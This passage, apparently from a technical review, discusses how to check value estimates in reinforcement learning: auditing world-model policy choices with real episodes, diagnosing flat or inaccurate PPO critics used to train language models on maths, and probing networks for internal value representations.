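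The researchers then asked whether a few real episodes could confirm the choice. Their method, RAVEL, runs two policies from the same real starting conditions and compares each return with the model's prediction. It uses the difference between the two prediction errors to correct the predicted gap between the policies' returns, and rejects a policy only when the corrected gap is larger than the margin of error. Using the same starting conditions should reduce noise if the model makes similar errors for both policies in the same episode.

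Matching the two policies' starts changed the standard deviation by less than 3%, and the correlation between their errors was only 0.007 on cheetah-run and 0.090 on walker-walk. Different policies soon take the robot into different situations, where the model makes different errors. Average errors can therefore cancel across many episodes even though the errors in individual episodes are almost unrelated.

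With eight audits, which took 64 real episodes, RAVEL certified 13.2% of its decisions on cheetah-run and none on walker-walk. With two or four audits, it certified none on either task.

Much of the indecision comes from the margin of error, which has to hold for every pair and every stopping point at once. For eight candidates and 95% confidence, the published formula gives a margin after eight audits of about 1.6 times the largest difference in errors that the method allows for. With no audits at all, that assumed limit would itself be the margin, and it takes about 22 audits for the formula's margin to fall below it. The intervals contained the true gap more than 99.7% of the time, another sign that they were wider than necessary. The low certification rates are therefore weaker evidence about the value of real episodes than they seem, although a formula that gave narrower intervals wouldn't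 fix the missing correlation.

Real episodes improved RAVEL's uncertified choices. On walker-walk, eight audits cut the average loss from 0.069 to 0.018 on a normalised scale. A method that used only real episodes had a higher loss than RAVEL with two or four audits, but a lower loss with eight (0.012).

In a final test, ten policies per task trained for 500 more steps inside the fixed model. Their average real returns fell by 22 on cheetah-run and 29 on walker-walk, while the model predicted falls of only 5 and 17. One policy's real return dropped from 329 to 150, but its imagined return rose from 372 to 373. A ranking made before such training is therefore weak evidence about the resulting policies.

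The study covers two tasks, one episode length and one set of 45 policies for each task. The 200 candidate lists of each length show how the choice of list affects the results, but they overlap heavily, so they can't replace independent training runs.

### When the residual and a broader test disagree

Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, asks which errors in a world model predict poor planning. The study uses five released models of different sizes on the cheetah-run task, all from TD-MPC2, a planner that searches in latent states.

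The broader test starts from a recorded state, uses the model to predict five steps ahead with the recorded actions, and compares the result with the latent state for the recorded outcome. It measures differences in predicted reward, in value and along 16 main directions of variation in the latent states. It divides each difference by its normal range so that no single quantity dominates the total. Unlike the spread of V₀, V₁ and later estimates, this test needs real data.

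| Parameters | Return | Bellman residual | Reward error | Broader error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 2.65 | 0.042 | 0.91 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 1.33 | 0.028 | 0.30 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 2.78 | 0.053 | 0.28 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 2.67 | 0.031 | 0.36 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 6.73 | 0.091 | 2.62 |

A perfect measure of error would have a rank correlation of −1 with return. The broader error had a correlation of −0.90, compared with −0.30 for the reward error and −0.10 for the Bellman residual. Choosing by the broader error would have selected the model with the highest return. The model with the smallest Bellman residual, which had 5 million parameters, achieved less than a third of that return.

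All three measures identified the worst model, whose residual was more than twice any other model's. The residual failed to rank the other four correctly. Three of them had almost the same residual, but their returns ranged from 13.3 to 91.5.

With only five models, a measure unrelated to return would still show a correlation of −0.90 or lower in one of every 24 possible orderings. Vakalis recalculated the correlation with different samples of recorded states and found it stable, but that doesn't make up for the small number of models. The largest model's failure is also specific to this task, since the same model planned well on four related ones.

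The broader test may work better partly because of its scaling. TD-MPC2's reward errors are tiny compared with its value errors, so the residual almost entirely reflects the difference between the values of the imagined and real next states. Vakalis reports that dividing each error by its normal range also recovers the order of the returns. An auditor could try that correction before building a test of the whole latent state.

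## Do the critics used to train language models pass?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems in mathematics and programming. The model is the policy, and at each step it adds one token (a word or part of a word) to its answer. The state is the question plus the text so far. Usually a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If there are no earlier rewards and γ = 1, the true value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

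Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, uses a critic to estimate this probability at every token. In the simplest setup, the training signal for a token is the final reward minus the critic's value just before that token. GRPO, an alternative without a critic, samples a group of complete answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the value at every token.

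Critics used to train language models can have large errors even when their Bellman residuals are close to zero almost everywhere, and researchers have had to find those errors in another way. This happens even though language model training is, in theory, an excellent setting for a Bellman check. Adding a token has no random outcome, and the model supplies the probability of each possible next token, so a checker can calculate the residual at any partial answer. The limit on an answer's length also rules out the false solutions that undiscounted tasks can have.

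### Sampling the rest of the answer

A checker can estimate the true value of a partial answer by having the model finish it many times and counting the share of correct results. This Monte Carlo estimate needs no special simulator, because the text so far is the whole state. VinePPO, a training method that Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses such estimates in place of a critic. Several later papers use them to test critics.

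Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested the critic of a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on maths problems. They cut each of 64 answers at 19 evenly spaced points and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from every point, stopping early once the margin of error fell to 4 percentage points. The values estimated from these samples often changed sharply between points, while the critic's values stayed nearly level and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening. During training the critic got better at telling successful answers from failed ones, but its values varied less within each answer.

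In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested only whether the critic's value moves in the same direction as the sampled chance of success. In one answer, a correct step led to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The sampled chance of success fell by 0.992 between the two, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. Over the whole test, the critic of an 8-billion-parameter model got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, so random guessing would have done as well.

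Noise in the sampled values pulls any critic's score towards 50%, but it doesn't explain this result. In a separate comparison with a fixed policy, leaving out the least certain changes raised the standard critic's score only from 50.5% to 51.2%. A critic whose estimates stay level is sometimes right, though, because at the last checkpoint the sampled value didn't change over about half of the intervals. The test excluded those intervals.

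If the values are level, what level do they settle at? Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, built the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) to find out. One part contains about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 maths problems. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained a critic on its answers and compared the critic's values with averages over 20 continuations. On answers the critic had not seen, its average error was 0.161. Using GRPO's group average at every token gave 0.164. Even on answers from its own training data, the critic's error was 0.152. Its values clustered tightly around the group average, so it had learned roughly how hard each question was and little about how each answer was going. (An average over 20 continuations has a standard error of up to 0.11, so even exact values would have shown some error.)

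### Why the values flatten

Because the reward arrives only at the end, standard training gives every token in an answer the same target, the final reward R. Let vₜ be the critic's value at token t and v̄ its average over the answer. Li and colleagues split the training loss into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the critic's values within the answer. For a given average, the loss on that answer is lowest when all the values are equal, so training directly penalises variation.

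This can't be the whole explanation, because the true values give the lowest expected loss over many answers. Suppose every answer starts with a 50% chance of success, which changes halfway through to 90% or 10%. A critic that always gives 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. The true values have an expected loss of 0.25 in the first half and 0.09 in the second, for an average of 0.17. Their variance within each answer adds 0.04 to the loss, but the squared error of their average falls from 0.25 to 0.13. Training therefore favours a critic that recognises the turning point, and the variance penalty does harm while the critic can't yet recognise it.

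Li and colleagues propose repetition as the second cause. Neighbouring partial answers share nearly all their text, so they produce similar activations in the critic and similar updates to its weights. Thousands of tokens therefore provide far fewer independent training examples, and an update at one token also changes the critic's predicted values at nearby tokens.

The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole. As the maze grew and the training settings stayed fixed, the critic's values became smoother from cell to cell and less accurate. This is evidence that flattening isn't peculiar to language, although spreading the same amount of training over more cells could produce a similar trend.

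Their remedy is to train the critic at only a few points in each answer: 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus 95% in long answers. The critic still gives a value at every token. Compared with standard training, this cut the mean squared error at the first three points by 36%, 11% and 21% respectively. The researchers subtracted each answer's average before measuring, so these figures reflect errors in how the values change within an answer, but not in their overall level. The errors were also measured at the same points where the new critic was trained, so its accuracy elsewhere is less certain.

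The language models' average scores on seven maths benchmarks also improved, from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. When the three points were placed at random instead of evenly, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly worse than with standard training. Both placements limit the variance penalty to three values, so the spacing, or the coverage of the end of the answer, seems to matter more than limiting the penalty.

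### Building a better critic

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic's output instead. They start from Bayes' rule, which describes how a new observation should change a probability. The odds of success are V/(1 − V), and adding a token changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(token | success)/P(token | failure)

If a token is three times as likely in answers that will succeed as in those that will fail, it triples the odds of success, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.75. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding logarithms, so the new critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total to a probability. The training target is still the final reward, so these numbers may not match the logarithms of the true ratios.

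With a fixed policy, the new form of critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. On the clearer changes, they were right 53.9% and 51.1% of the time. Both critics were close to chance, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's maths score rose from 37.5% with standard PPO to 45.9%. A large gain in the policy is therefore weak evidence that its critic is accurate.

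Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the training signal agreed with sampled values 15 to 20 percentage points more often. That measure is a poor test of accuracy, because if a critic's values lie strictly between 0 and 1, reward minus value is positive for every correct answer and negative for every wrong one, however inaccurate the values are.

Making the critic larger doesn't seem to help either. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed model, with ten runs at each size. The errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between runs. The researchers suspect that some values take more step-by-step computation than a single pass through a network allows. Their alternative critic writes out its reasoning before giving a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

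These generative critics had lower errors than ordinary critics at every size, and their errors fell as they grew. On problems like those in training, the mean squared error was 20% lower than an ordinary critic's. On two less familiar sets, it was about half the ordinary critic's. In a test of picking the best of eight possible next passages, the generative critic succeeded 33% of the time and the ordinary one 20%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Training with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per round as standard PPO and raised the final average maths score from 50.4% to 51.9%.

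GPT-5, a strong general model, estimated the values less accurately than the trained critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129 compared with 0.051. A value depends on which model will finish the answer, and a smaller model may have almost no chance of succeeding from a step where GPT-5 would succeed. Generative critics are also harder to audit because their scores move in increments of 0.1 and scoring the same text twice may give different results. Some TD errors will therefore come from the coarse scale or the variation between runs, not from the critic's judgement.

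### Good summary scores

Developers often monitor a critic through its explained variance:

1 − variance of (return − V)/variance of return

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a constant, and below 0 for a critic that adds noise. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports it for an agent with 122 billion parameters that works in a computer terminal, sometimes making more than 300 tool calls per task. A critic trained in advance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In another run, a critic without this training began at −33.6 and stayed below zero for 30 of 58 recorded steps. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so advance training may not account for the whole difference. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate increased its explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the agent's reward stayed flat.

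A critic can have high explained variance even if its values stay flat within each answer. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that recognises the type of task and repeats 0.9 or 0.1 at every token has an explained variance of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, even if the true chance of success varies widely within each answer. In the main run of Yang and colleagues, the reward was the number of tests passed divided by 20, and the number of tests varied from task to task, with a median of 4 and a maximum of about 35. A critic could therefore explain much of the variance from the task alone. Constant errors also don't affect explained variance, because adding the same amount to every value changes neither the variance of the errors nor the variance of the returns.

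A critic can also be well calibrated on finished answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the critic's value at the last token as a measure of confidence. On 100 very hard maths problems, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.061 for the critic, compared with 0.160 for GPT-5 when asked to state its confidence. But on a set of factual questions unlike anything in its training, the critic's gap was 0.665.

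Within an answer, the same critic's values changed too late. They fell when the model noted a contradiction or resorted to guessing, but not at the earlier mistake that caused the contradiction. They rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that led to it. The evidence is thin, consisting of preliminary experiments and two published examples, with no measurement of how often this happens.

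Wu and colleagues say the delay occurs because the critic is meant to predict final success, not the correctness of each step. That explanation seems incomplete, because a mistake that ruins an answer lowers the chance of success as soon as the model makes it, as happened after the false claim about x = 0. A late drop in the critic's value would be correct only if the model usually notices and repairs such mistakes. Sampling continuations from just before and just after the mistake would show whether it does.

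### What each check detects and costs

A flat critic looks almost perfect on one-step checks, like the flat forecast in an earlier section. A mistake partway through an answer may cut the true chance of success from 0.9 to 0, but if the critic stays at 0.5, every TD error before the last token is zero.

Checking a longer span doesn't help by itself. With γ = 1 and no rewards along the way, the TD errors over a span add up to the difference between the critic's values at the start and end. For a flat critic, that difference is zero over a span of any length, unless the span reaches the end of the answer.

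Longer spans help detect slow drift, since an average rise of 0.0005 per token adds up to 0.5 over 1,000 tokens. The critic's value can justifiably rise that much over one answer, but if the average rise over many answers is that large, the critic is inconsistent.

When a check covers a span that runs to the end of an answer, it compares the critic's prediction with the actual result. Training logs contain these results, but each is only a 1 or a 0, so the checker has to average over groups of answers. A critic that predicts each question's average result passes if the checker groups answers by question, but it fails if the checker groups partial answers by a feature that affects the result, such as whether they already contain a mistake. Someone has to think of that feature and label the text for it.

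| Check | New text needed | What it finds in a critic with flat values |
|---|---|---|
| One-step residuals | None | An error at the last token |
| Spans within the answer | None | Nothing, though they reveal slow drift in other critics |
| Spans to the end | None | Wrong averages in groups the checker has chosen |
| Fresh continuations | A great deal | A wrong value at any chosen point |

The standard error of a sampled value is at most 0.35 with two continuations, 0.11 with 20 and 0.044 with 128. Wang and colleagues sampled 128 continuations at each of nine points in an answer. If each continuation is about as long as the rest of the original answer, auditing one answer this way requires generating as much text as 576 complete answers. Their whole test used about 5.9 million continuations.

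Chen and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the average of two continuations was more accurate than the trained critic in all five subject areas, while a single continuation was less accurate in all five. On general maths, the average error was 0.160 for two continuations, 0.187 for the critic and 0.235 for a single continuation.

An auditor who wants only the critic's overall error can manage with one new continuation per partial answer. Let R₁ be the result of the original answer and R₂ the result of the new continuation. The average of

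(V − R₁) × (V − R₂)

equals the mean squared value error, for the same reason that two independent draws reveal the squared residual. The critic must not have trained on the original answer, or V and R₁ will be related. If a critic gives 0.5 to partial answers whose true values are 0.9 or 0.1, the average product is 0.16, and about 1,000 partial answers from separate questions would measure it to within roughly 0.01. This would expose a flat critic cheaply, but it wouldn't show which steps the critic had misjudged.

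### Looking for a value inside the model

A model trained without a critic has no value outputs to test, but it may still represent something like a value internally. To look for one, a checker can train a probe, a simple formula that turns the network's activations into a single number, to minimize the squared TD errors along recorded episodes. The hope is that a quantity that obeys the Bellman equation is the model's own estimate of future reward.

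Many other quantities also satisfy the Bellman condition. A probe that always outputs the same number does as well as a flat critic, with no TD error before the last token. If the checker leaves out the rewards to avoid building an assumed goal into the probe, a constant fits perfectly.

Rewarding the probe for varied outputs would not fix the problem, because a probe could output 1 for geometry questions and 0 for all others. Its outputs would vary a great deal, but the topic doesn't change during an answer, so the TD errors before the last token would still be zero. It would not be enough either to record noisy versions of the policy, train a probe for each, and require the original policy's values to be higher. The probes can meet this requirement by subtracting a constant from every value of the noisy policies, which again leaves the earlier TD errors unchanged.

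Training the probe to predict actual returns removes these solutions, but it also weakens the conclusion, because the probe may combine facts that help predict success even if the model never combines them. In one attempt to find value-like features in a network that plays Pong, the features that stood out in the middle layers were which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both help predict who will score next, but neither is an estimate of return. A more direct test is to plan with the probe's values and check whether the resulting choices match the model's, but this is practical only when there are few actions to compare.
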